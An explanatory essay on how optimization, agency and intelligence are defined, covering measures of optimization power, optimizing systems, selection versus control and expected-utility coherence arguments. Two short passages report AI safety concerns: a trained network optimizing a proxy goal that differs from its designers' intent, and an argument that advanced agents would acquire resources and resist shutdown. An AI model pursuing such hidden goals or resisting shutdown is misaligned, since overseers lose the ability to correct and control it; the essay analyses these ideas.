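# Optimization, Agency and Intelligence: How They Are Defined and Whether Each Requires the Others

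## The question and its terms

Optimization, agency and intelligence are three concepts that biologists, philosophers and computer scientists use to explain why some things reliably reach particular results. Optimization is the tendency of a process to end in a small set of outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely, and an optimizer is a part of the world that does the optimizing. An agent, on the usual account, has preferences and acts on them under uncertainty, though writers dispute nearly every part of this definition. Intelligence is defined even more loosely: some people use the word to mean skill at reaching goals, and others skill at understanding the world. Human beings seem to fit all three terms, which makes it easy to treat them as one idea, but this is much harder to do with natural selection.

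Natural selection produced the eye and the brain without foresight. Genes become more common when the bodies they build leave more copies of them in the next generation, and over millions of years the small differences add up to intricate organs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, stresses in *An Alien God* (2007) that nothing stands outside this process and decides which genes would be good to have. He uses the human retina to show the result. Its light-sensitive cells sit at the back, and the nerves come out at the front and have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer would turn the cells round and reroute the nerves at the same time, but no single mutation does both, and an animal with only one of the changes would be blind.

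The process is also slow, and biologists can calculate how slow. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the formula for the time a beneficial gene takes to spread through a whole population:

generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the size of the population and s is the gene's advantage, so s = 0.03 means its carriers have on average 1.03 times as many children as everyone else. Such a gene takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Most die out first, since a new gene's chance of spreading is roughly 2s, or 6% in this case. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, and can design one part to serve another that does not exist yet. Natural selection cannot do this because, as Yudkowsky writes in *Thou Art Godshatter*, it depends on actual consequences, while a brain can imagine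 them.

It is unclear whether natural selection is intelligent. It has produced self-replicating machines the size of a butterfly, which no engineer could do when Yudkowsky wrote, yet nothing in the process represents a wing or a lens. People also talk as if it were an agent. Scientific American's *The Urgency of Agency* attributes this partly to the English language, which makes it easy to conflate intentional action with Darwinian selection, which needs no intentions. What the agent would be is also uncertain, because Yudkowsky counts as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Fox genes spread by building foxes that catch rabbits, and rabbit genes spread by building rabbits that get away. A harder question is whether natural selection had to produce agents to get intelligent results. Its most intelligent products are animals that perceive, want and act. Agency may have been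 necessary for their intelligence, or they may be agents only because of what bodies are for.

### Being, coming from and containing an optimizer

A thing can be an optimizer, be the product of one, or contain one. People arguing about agency and intelligence often switch between these relations without saying so.

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan argues that a natural definition of optimization is too broad. Under this definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. A bottle lid keeps water in the bottle far more reliably than having no lid would, so the definition implies that the lid is optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the lid is a rigid object and the optimizer was whoever designed it.

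A defender of the definition can reply that "a rigid object of a certain shape" already describes the lid simply and completely, so nobody needs to call it an optimizer. Filan grants that this weakens the example, though he is uncomfortable with the move, and offers his liver as a more complicated one. Without his liver he would be dead and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher than it would otherwise be, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise it much further. Yet it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. The liver is connected to his income because evolution produced it while selecting for organisms that reproduce. He allows that the liver optimizes some aspects of digestion, so the product of an optimizer can also be an optimizer, but for something different.

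That possibility is Filan's practical concern. Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to control a machine, using a procedure that automatically and repeatedly adjusts the network to earn a high score. The procedure is an optimizer and the network is its product. Unknown to the engineer, the network may also optimize, choosing actions that do well by some measure that has so far correlated with the score. Filan (2021) later interviewed the researcher Evan Hubinger about this case and about how such a network's goals could differ from the goals people used to select it. In an older example from biology, natural selection produced human drives through their effect on reproduction, but people with those drives use contraceptives.

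A system can contain an optimizer without being one. A city contains chess players, but it does not follow that the city plays chess. Similarly, natural selection operates in populations that include animals with goals, but this leaves open whether selection itself has goals.

### Three claims

With those relations apart, it is possible to put precisely three claims about how optimization, agency and intelligence depend on one another.

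1. Every mind comes from optimization.
2. Not everything optimized is intelligent.
3. An optimizer can be or yield something intelligent only by being or producing an agent.

The claim that every mind comes from optimization is about how minds arise, so a mind could satisfy it without optimizing anything itself. The biological case for the claim seems strong at first. *The Selfish Machine*, citing Richard Dawkins, describes natural selection as the only known natural mechanism that can bring about functional complexity. The essay *Optimisation* makes a related claim about a wider class of things. It separates success that comes from predicting what will work (a hacker looking for a way into a secure system) from success that comes from selection (bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic), and holds that everything in the predictive group originally emerged from selection. The claim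 about minds is riskier when applied to every possible mind, including one that came together by chance, than when limited to the minds anyone has met.

Whether some optimized things are not intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. A bottle cap is optimized and may seem obviously unintelligent. But if intelligence is the power to bring about particular outcomes, with no minimum amount required, then even very simple things have a little of it. The claim that some optimized things are not intelligent also matters because, if it is true, a clever design is not enough to show that the thing designed is intelligent.

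The claim about agents is the most contested. An intelligent thing can satisfy it either by being an agent or by having been produced by one. Even if natural selection is not an agent, it fits the claim as long as the intelligent things it produced are agents. On a loose reading, an agent anywhere in the thing's history is enough. This makes the claim nearly empty, because humans are agents if anything is, and so no machine they build could be a counterexample. On the stricter reading, which is the one worth testing, an intelligent thing must be an agent if the process that directly shaped it was not.

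The answer then depends largely on whether understanding the world is enough for intelligence. The forum post *What is the connection between the concepts of intelligence and optimization?* raises this question using Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis about the data and favours the simpler ones. The post describes it as feeling like a superintelligence. It contains excellent models of the world but does not seem to push the world toward any particular state. To get an agent, one has to add something that chooses actions. An opponent can answer that a predictor that never acts is a component of an intelligent system and should not count as one itself. The dispute is then partly about what the word "intelligence" means.

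### Behaviour and inner structure

How people judge these claims depends on whether they look at what a system does or how it does it. *Behavior versus structure*, a page on the foundations of agency, defines a system's behaviour as its actions as a function of its observations. In mathematics, a function is a set of ordered pairs of inputs and outputs, and two functions are equal if they have the same pairs. The definition therefore does not specify how the outputs are produced. A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next, and a system can have one without being an agent.

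Structure is the mechanism that produces the outputs, and every computable function can be computed by infinitely many mechanisms. The expressions x + x and 2x give the same result for every number, but one is an addition and the other a multiplication. In sorting, such differences have practical effects. Bubble sort repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Quicksort picks an element, divides the rest into smaller and larger, and then does the same to each part. Both return the same sorted list, but quicksort is usually far faster on long lists. The pairs of inputs and outputs don't show this difference, because speed is a property of the method.

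For agency, the distinction is between agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure. Agent-like behaviour is steering toward particular outcomes across many circumstances, whatever the system's internal workings. Agent-like structure is an internal organization, which the companion page *Agent* divides into five parts: a boundary between the system and its environment, channels for input and output, a world model (information from which the system can predict the results of actions), a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning or search, that picks actions using the model and the values. The parts need not be cleanly separate, and a system can have this structure to varying degrees.

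Definitions of an optimizer also divide into behavioural and structural ones. One behavioural answer in the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* is that a thing is more like an optimizer the more successfully it converges on a target from any starting point and past any obstacle. The structural definition that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, which *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* adopts, requires a system to search internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A thing might meet either definition without meeting the other. Filan wants a structural definition because an optimizer may be dangerous to run, so it would help to recognize one from its code before anyone runs it. Observed behaviour covers only some situations,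 whereas the structure determines what the system will do in the rest. It is still an open conjecture that the right behaviour, over a wide enough range of situations, guarantees the structure.

The clearest way to distinguish behaviour from structure is to consider a giant lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input history with a stored response. Programmers use small lookup tables. To multiply two whole numbers from 1 to 100, for example, a program can do the arithmetic each time or find the answer among 10,000 stored entries. Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) discusses the version that interests philosophers, a table that holds a human being's response to everything that person could ever see or hear. Even a table covering only conversations of twenty remarks, with ten words per remark and a vocabulary of 850 words, would need about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries, and the table for a whole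 person would not fit in the universe. But if it existed, it would act exactly as the person does while only retrieving stored responses.

Yudkowsky is writing there about consciousness, and he asks where the table came from. He argues that if someone computed its entries from a description of a brain, then the words it produces come from that brain, much as the voice on a telephone comes from the speaker at the other end. If someone instead drew the table by pure luck from a bin of all possible tables, its words have no such source. A table drawn by luck is also a hard case for the claim that every mind comes from optimization, if a lookup table can be a mind at all.

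### The other test cases

Natural selection, the bottle cap and the giant lookup table are three of eight cases that are useful for testing definitions. Several of these cases are already familiar. A wiki page called *Comparison of terms related to agency* includes evolution, the bottle cap, the thermostat and a chess program among its examples for checking a definition. A bottle cap is a good test of an account of optimization but little use for testing an account of rational preference, so each definition needs to be checked only against the cases that bear on it. The other five cases are listed below.

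- A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever someone lets it go. *Introduction to optimization* deliberately counts balls rolling into basins as optimization and treats agents as a special class within it; Dovetail's *Optimization*, from a research group that studies agency, agrees, and adds that agents, unlike the ball, are "trying" to make the change.
- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warm enough. It senses one quantity and has two actions.
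- A digger wasp brings a paralysed insect to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there while she goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags it inside. In the usual telling, if an experimenter moves the insect a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she will repeat this many times over.
- A chess program searches through possible moves and the replies to them, scores the positions that result, and plays the move that leads to the best score. The search is explicit, and the only world it covers is a chessboard.
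- A language model that has learned only to predict the next word continues whatever text someone gives it. A participant in the forum thread on optimizers calls such models "clearly intelligent" and yet less like optimizers than AlphaGo, a program that always tries to win at the board game Go, because a different opening text sends the model off toward something entirely different.

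## What optimization is and how it is measured

One way to measure optimization is to work out how unlikely the result would have been without any. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) sets out how to do this. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure, which is a rule that gives each outcome a weight. If there are finitely many outcomes, the simplest measure counts each of them once. One then takes all the outcomes ranked at least as high as the one that actually happened, finds what share of the total weight they make up, and converts that share into bits:

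bits of optimization = −log₂(share of outcomes ranked at least as high)

Each additional bit halves the share. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because the shares can be extremely small. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Suppose a panel has ten switches, each either up or down, so there are 1,024 possible settings. An operator wants the first eight switches up and doesn't care about the other two, so four settings satisfy her. If she ends up with one of them, the share of settings at least as good as hers is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the score is 8 bits, one for each switch she cared about.

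The score depends on the ranking. If her colleague prefers settings with more of the first eight switches down, then every setting is at least as good as hers by his ranking, and the score is 0 bits. The score also depends on the weights. Suppose the switches have springs that leave each one up 90% of the time if nobody touches it. The first eight will then all be up about 43% of the time, so the operator's result scores only about 1.2 bits.

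In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair of Dovetail makes the same point about a rocket that carries samples home from another planet. The samples' arrival is astonishing if they could have been anywhere in the space around the two planets, and less so to someone who knows how much energy the fuel will release. The weights represent what a person expected, so two people with different knowledge can both calculate correctly and get different scores.

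Low scores mean little. Altair works through three coin flips, ranked by the number of heads:

| Heads | Share of results at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 |

Someone flipping a fair coin with no skill at all will score at least one bit half the time.

A high score would be very surprising if nothing were optimizing, so Yudkowsky treats it as evidence that something was. But any result comes top of some ranking. If thirty coin flips land in a random-looking order, someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that order, and the score would be 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a hypothesis about a mind and its goal is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. Here, stating the goal takes as long as listing the flips. A goal doesn't help describe a coin that always lands heads either, because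 "it always lands heads" is already a complete description. The idea of optimization is useful when people can predict the end result but not the steps that lead to it, as with a strong chess player.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out another problem. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that none is present, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Another commenter complained that the measure doesn't account for how many attempts the process needed. An operator who goes straight to the right setting and one who flips switches at random until she likes the result both score 8 bits. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint that effort is a separate matter. He includes it only in his definition of intelligence, which is *efficient* optimization across many domains.

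### Systems that return to their targets

Yudkowsky's measure applies to a result, while Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), looks at how a whole system moves over time. He calls a system an "optimizing system" if it tends to move from a large set of configurations into a much smaller one, and keeps doing so even if disturbed on the way.

- The system is a closed physical system. It includes both the thing doing the work and the thing it works on, and Flint doesn't assume that anyone can separate them.
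- The basin of attraction is the set of configurations from which the system will reach its target. It always has an edge.
- The target set contains the configurations in which the system ends up, and it has to be small compared with the basin.
- Robustness means that the system still reaches the target set after a disturbance. It only has to withstand some kinds of disturbance.

Flint's clearest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, calculates which direction would reduce the error, takes a small step that way, and repeats. If a programmer overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next step begins to correct the change, and the program still arrives at 1.41421356. Most software doesn't recover this way. Overwriting a variable in a running web server will probably crash it or produce the wrong output.

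A ball in a bowl also qualifies. The basin is every position inside the bowl, the target is the bottom, and the ball still gets there after a push. Flint notes that this system is robust in only a few respects, because the ball stops rolling if someone turns it into a cube. A barrier across the slope would also stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the system that includes the robot is more robust. For Flint, optimization is therefore a matter of degree. But the robot also adds weaknesses, since changing a single bit of its memory might disable it.

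With a thermostat, the system consists of the room, the heater, the thermostat, a power supply and the cold air outside. The room can start at many temperatures and ends up within a degree or so of the setting. The temperature recovers if someone opens a window for a minute, but not if someone cuts the wire to the sensor. A thermostat that controls only heating has a basin with an obvious edge, because in a heatwave it can switch off the heater but can't cool the room to the setting.

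A team building a house is the most robust of these examples. Flint imagines the builders sealed in a chamber with food, light, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) uses the same example and adds a skilled chess player, who steers many different positions towards checkmate. It describes both as reducing uncertainty, because the materials or the pieces could start in many arrangements but end in one of a few.

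These systems also differ in how easily someone can give them a new target, which Flint calls retargetability. Someone can retarget a thermostat by turning a dial, and a robot by making a small change to its memory. A ball in a bowl has nothing similar to adjust, so changing where it stops requires reshaping the bowl. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all of its cells.

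### Objections to Flint's definition

Many people are reluctant to call a ball in a bowl an optimizing system. According to *Defining optimization*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, this is because optimization interests them for being surprising or impressive. Dovetail counts the ball anyway, which seems reasonable as long as this isn't taken to mean that the ball is intelligent. A greater worry is that the definition may cover almost everything. Flint says that billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because if someone moves one of them, they come to rest in a different arrangement. A reader replied that the target set could be every arrangement in which the balls are at rest, and Flint agreed that the table then qualifies, so whether it counts depends on which target set is chosen.

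Death and disorder are also awkward targets, because a human body can start in a wide range of conditions and will end up dead, and a fallen leaf will end up as dirt. Flint replies that these target sets are not small. Nearly all the ways to arrange the atoms of a body are disordered, so a decaying body moves into most of the space of possibilities. He says the same about the universe as a whole, which is drifting towards maximum disorder and is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. The reply works for these cases, although Flint never says how small a target set has to be.

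Heat makes the size of the target harder to judge. As a ball settles, friction turns its energy of motion into heat, which spreads among many molecules. If one counts every arrangement of the molecules, the system has more possible end states than starting states. The target is small only if one counts the ball's positions and ignores the heat.

Yudkowsky had earlier imagined a switch that determines whether the world survives. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty, and the laws of thermodynamics require one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a single photon of waste heat. This is worthwhile because people care about the switch and not about the photon. Flint's definition doesn't use a ranking, but it still depends on someone's choice of what to count.

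Another objection is that optimization doesn't have to take time. To find the value of x that minimizes (x − 3)², a program could start with a guess and improve it step by step. It could also differentiate the expression to get 2(x − 3), set that equal to zero and get x = 3. The second method solves an optimization problem without a series of improving guesses that could be disturbed. A defender of Flint can reply that the computer still passes through a series of physical states and ends in one where its memory holds the number 3. However, a program that stores a 3 without solving anything does the same, so by this reasoning it would also count as optimizing, as would much else.

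The definition also excludes some things that it arguably should include. Suppose a very capable machine's only job is to keep a chess set exactly as it is, and it gives up as soon as anyone moves a piece. Its basin and target set are identical, so it does not meet the definition, however well it guards the board.

### Selection and control

Two processes with the same score in bits can reach their results in very different ways. Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimization" for two kinds of process and make mistakes when they confuse them.

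Selection means trying many candidates and keeping the best. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search method that might look for a short delivery route. It constructs a route, measures its length, alters it and measures again, and after many rounds outputs one route. It can try any route at any time, a bad one wastes only computing time, and trying one route doesn't change the length of the others.

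Control means steering a single course of events as it unfolds. A heat-seeking missile makes only one flight and never tries out alternatives. It has to adjust its course using what its sensors detect, and each adjustment affects which later ones are possible.

This affects how optimization is measured. One can score the route finder by comparing its output with a route chosen at random. Scoring the missile requires deciding what it would have done otherwise, which might be to fly straight, tumble, or stay on the ground. The controller's objective may also be unclear, because a controller need not contain an explicit statement of it.

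Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one game in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many candidates. The search can be only as good as the program's model of the game, but the controller's success depends on what happens in the actual game. Selection also often produces controllers. Natural selection tests genes in the real world, and engineers can train a neural network to control a robot by testing it in a simulation.

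Hubinger and colleagues' structural definition of an optimizer requires an internal search, so it covers selection but not control. Demski is not sure that this is right, because the definition excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments. It would also exclude a missile that tracks its target with a simple world model but calculates its course from a formula. He considers a controller with a search inside it clearly agent-like, but thinks things start to become agent-like somewhere before that point.

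Demski also has trouble saying exactly where the line between selection and control falls. When a gambler chooses between slot machines whose odds never change, all the machines remain available and no choice affects the next, as in selection. But every pull wins or loses real money, so Demski considers it control. He tries defining selection as optimization in which only the final result matters, but natural selection, which he thinks is obviously selection, operates on animals whose lives and deaths matter as they happen.

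Demski therefore considers the reply that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Someone can study how a chess program compares moves, or watch from outside to see whether it wins. This view fits the difficult cases better than a strict division does, and it means one system can be both. The distinction is still useful, because a chess program can find a move that is excellent by its own scoring and still lose the game. Demski says at the end that he is still somewhat confused about this.

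### The bottle cap

Filan's bottle cap example shows why a high score doesn't identify an optimizer. Suppose a capped one-litre bottle of water stands in a sealed 1,024-litre box, and treat every position in the box as equally likely for each water molecule. A molecule then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in the bottle, so each one that is there contributes 10 bits. A litre of water has about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules, which makes the total more than 10²⁶ bits. But the cap achieves very little compared with leaving the upright bottle uncapped, because most of the water would stay in it for days anyway.

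Even with a sensible baseline, the score measures only the outcome, so we need some other way to identify what produced it. Yudkowsky calls a Toyota Corolla an "optimized" object because it is unusually useful for people's goals, but this doesn't imply that the car optimizes anything. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues, whom Demski quotes, say that bottle caps "have been optimized to keep water in place." If the manufacturer switches to bottles with wider necks, the designer will draw a wider cap, but the existing caps won't change size.

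The definitions based on how a thing behaves over time handle this case better. Flint says that the bottle, cap and water are not an optimizing system, because the water starts inside the bottle and merely stays there. Drawing a larger basin that includes water outside the bottle doesn't help, because nothing tends to bring back a molecule that gets out. Demski doesn't consider the cap a controller in any interesting sense, because it has no meaningful sensors or actuators (parts that act on the world).

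Flint goes further and doubts that looking for the optimizer is generally useful. He answers Filan's question about the liver and the bank balance by saying that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the liver is a necessary part of it. He thinks asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This is persuasive for livers, but less so for bottle caps, where the designer and the product are clearly different. Dovetail reserves the word "optimizer" for cases where one can attribute the optimization to a particular region of the system.

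### Putting states in order

A configuration is either inside or outside Flint's target set, but many goals can be met to different degrees. Flint himself notes that a bank balance has no upper limit. Dovetail's definition replaces the target set with an ordering of all the states a system could be in. An optimizing system is then one whose trajectory, the series of states it passes through, goes up the ordering.

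Altair requires that an ordering can compare any two states, though they can tie, and that if A ranks below B and B below C, then A ranks below C. The ordering doesn't have to be anyone's preference, and unlike a utility function, it doesn't measure how much better one state is than another. For a ball in a bowl, lower positions rank higher. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page on Dovetail's wiki, also treats time as an ordering, so the definition depends only on which of two moments came earlier and which of two states ranks higher.

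This is enough to tell whether a system is optimizing, but not whether it is optimizing more strongly than another. For that, one needs something extra, such as probabilities. Altair then uses Yudkowsky's bits and takes the difference between two states:

optimization from start to end = bits(end) − bits(start)

In the coin example, going from one head to three gains about 2.8 bits. A system that moves down the ordering gets a negative score, and one that does nothing gets zero. Dovetail uses "optimization power" to mean bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky uses it for the bits themselves.

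The definition ranks each state by what it is, not by what it will lead to. In Altair's rocket example, if all that matters is whether the samples are safely on Earth, then samples in a working rocket on the launch pad rank no higher than samples that blew up after launch, so the rocket makes no progress until it arrives. The definition also covers the program that solves for x in one step, because a computer whose memory holds the right answer ranks above one whose memory doesn't, and the definition doesn't require the program to recover from disturbances.

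One objection is that someone could watch any system, rank its states in the order they occurred, and declare that it was optimizing all along. Altair considers this objection important but solved. Yudkowsky's reply about the thirty coin flips also applies here, because an ordering copied from past events is no shorter than a record of them and predicts nothing about what comes next. But *Defining optimization* acknowledges that nobody has yet turned these ideas into a generally accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. In *About this wiki*, Altair describes the wiki's statements about optimization as Dovetail's opinion.

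### What the definitions leave out

None of these definitions requires beliefs, preferences or a boundary around an agent. Yudkowsky calls his ranking a preference ordering, but the calculation works with any ranking someone supplies. A thermostat can be a controller without believing anything about the room. The giant lookup table would also meet these definitions if it held all of a builder's responses and operated a suitable body, because it would rebuild the walls after someone removed them.

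A tree shows that optimization doesn't even require a boundary between an optimizer and what it optimizes. Flint points out that a tree keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch, and can sprout again from the stump if someone cuts through the trunk. Yet no part of the tree optimizes the rest. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors but doesn't make this particular tree grow, and the tree's DNA can't do anything without the cells around it.

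Altair keeps the concept this broad because he wants to understand optimization in general before he turns to agents. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of agents, thinks the general concept leaves out too much. In a review of Flint's essay, she argues that optimizing systems are just what mathematicians already call attractors, and that the clause about disturbances is redundant because a system pushed to another point in its basin will still reach the target. She also objects that the concept would put artificial intelligence in the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, although these dangers need very different solutions.

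Her own formula for agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. By contrast, a ball reaches the bottom of its own bowl without learning anything about the bowl, and it stops if it meets a barrier.

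## Preferences and choice under uncertainty

A doctor choosing a treatment may not know exactly what is wrong with the patient, and a chess player doesn't know how her opponent will reply. Both can choose only an action that makes some results more likely than others. The usual criterion for agency among economists and many philosophers is acting on preferences under this kind of uncertainty. Dovetail's orderings rank only the states a system could be in, but an agent in this sense also has to rank gambles among outcomes, consistently with how it ranks the outcomes themselves.

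### The four axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what this fit requires. They considered preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out their four axioms, which in plain words are:

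- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

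Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To calculate expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ)

Suppose a traveller would most like a week by the sea (A), then a weekend in the mountains (B), and least of all to stay at home (C). This ranking doesn't show how close B is to A. To find out, a friend offers her a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. If the gamble gives her a 90% chance of the sea, she takes it. At 50% she takes the mountains, and at 70% she doesn't mind which she gets. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, then B must be worth the same as the 70% gamble:

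U(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The friend can now predict other choices. A coin flip between the mountains and home has an expected utility of 0.35, so the traveller should find it exactly as good as a 35% chance of the sea and otherwise home. If she doesn't, she has violated one of the axioms. The values 1 and 0 are arbitrary. If the sea were assigned 100 and home 20, the mountains would get 76, and every prediction would stay the same. The 0.7 therefore means that the mountains are seven tenths of the way from home to the sea on the scale set by the risks she would take. It doesn't mean that she would enjoy the mountains 70% as much as the sea.

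A utility function is also a short description of a chooser. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries over them, but 500 numbers, one utility for each outcome, are enough to predict every choice.

This method requires known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel, which few real decisions have. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem that derives both the chooser's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Suppose the traveller can either bet on rain tomorrow or hold tickets in a draw where one of ten tickets wins, and the prize is the same. If she doesn't care which ticket she holds, each one has a probability of 1/10 for her. If she finds the bet on rain exactly as good as holding three tickets, rain has a probability of 0.3 for her. The prize can't be something like an umbrella, because it has to be worth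 the same to her whether or not it rains.

We can't infer both a person's beliefs and their desires from a single choice. Someone who goes out without an umbrella may think rain is unlikely, or may not mind getting wet. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues address this problem in language models by asking for the model's probabilities as well as its decision. They then work out which preferences would best explain the decisions. This is easier than Savage's approach, but it works only if the probabilities a model states are the ones that affect its decisions.

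### The money pump

The theorem doesn't show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, or that anyone will. Philosophers often defend the axioms with money pumps, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, introduces with a cycle of three preferences. With a small fee for each trade, the argument runs as follows:

1. A chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. She will pay a penny to swap what she has for something she prefers.
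3. A dealer offers her one swap after another. She starts with A, pays a penny to get C, pays another to get B, and pays a third to get A back.
4. She would rather have A and the three pennies than A alone.
5. It is irrational to have preferences that lead one to pay for something one could have kept for free.
6. Her preferences are therefore irrational.

After a hundred rounds she has lost three dollars and still has only A. The problem exists even without the dealer, because if someone offered her A, B and C at once, she would prefer one of the others to whichever she picked.

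A chooser who looks ahead can avoid this money pump. Suppose trading stops once she refuses an offer. When she has C, she can foresee that taking B will lead her to pay again for A. She prefers C to A, so she keeps C, having paid one penny for an option she did prefer. Gustafsson holds that a money pump should work even on someone who knows the whole decision problem in advance, so defenders of the argument need more elaborate sequences of offers.

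Researchers in AI safety have used similar reasoning to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. Their argument uses the idea of a dominated strategy, which is worse than some other available strategy in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. In Thornley's reconstruction, the first premise is that theorems show an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such agents will look like expected utility maximizers. Many who make this argument add that these agents will probably pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

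### Whether every behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the step from maximizing expected utility to pursuing goals. If outcomes can be whole histories of the world, then any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. For any system, one can define:

U(history) = 1 if the system's every action in that history is what it would actually do at that point, and 0 otherwise

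A robot that only twitches gets the highest possible score on its own version of this function, though nobody would say that it has a goal in any interesting sense. The victim of a money pump can also be described as maximizing utility, if she values the history in which she keeps trading in a circle and paying pennies to do so.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, summarizes the objection as follows. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function isn't enough to make a system goal-directed. The reply accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals.

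One way to restore the connection is to allow only utility functions that depend on outcomes. The circle of trades then counts as a loss again, because the chooser ends up with what she started with but less money. But this assumes that she cares about outcomes, which is most of what the argument was meant to prove. Another way is to reject any utility function that takes as long to write down as the behaviour itself, as Yudkowsky does with the thirty coin flips. This is close to Daniel Dennett's view that something is an agent if treating it as one helps to predict it.

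A third reply is that selection and training favour systems that care about results. An animal that wastes energy going in circles leaves fewer offspring, and engineers who reward programs for finishing tasks tend to get programs that finish them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah's conclusion. She claims that there is a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which is weaker than claiming that the axioms guarantee it.

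These are good reasons to expect many goal-directed systems, but they rest mostly on facts about selection and training, and the axioms add little by themselves. In a world without chance, independence and continuity would hardly matter, and the main requirement left would be a consistent ranking. It is hard to see how that alone could make something seek power. The theorem is more useful for describing how something that already cares about outcomes should weigh its risks.

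### Whether incoherent agents must lose

Thornley disputes an earlier step, arguing that the theorems people cite don't show that agents who violate the axioms are liable to follow dominated strategies.

| Result | Subject | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | When a utility function can represent someone's preferences | They don't mention losses |
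| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that lead someone to accept bets with a guaranteed loss | They restrict beliefs and leave preferences alone |
| Cox's theorem | When degrees of belief work like probabilities | It concerns neither losses nor preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Policies that no other policy dominates | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Money-pump arguments conclude that certain choosers end up worse off, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the chooser will behave. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. If completeness fails, their support for the other three axioms is in doubt too.

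Some readers thought Thornley was only disputing terminology. They found completeness reasonable and asked him for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system without it. This is a fair request, but anyone who claims that every capable system must satisfy completeness also has to defend that claim.

A person can lack a preference between two options in two ways, through indifference or through a preferential gap. Thornley's example of indifference is a choice between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. Adding one dollar to either pot makes a person prefer that pot. His example of a preferential gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who can't decide between these may still be unable to decide if the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so it is not a trivial requirement, even though a chooser always has to pick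 something.

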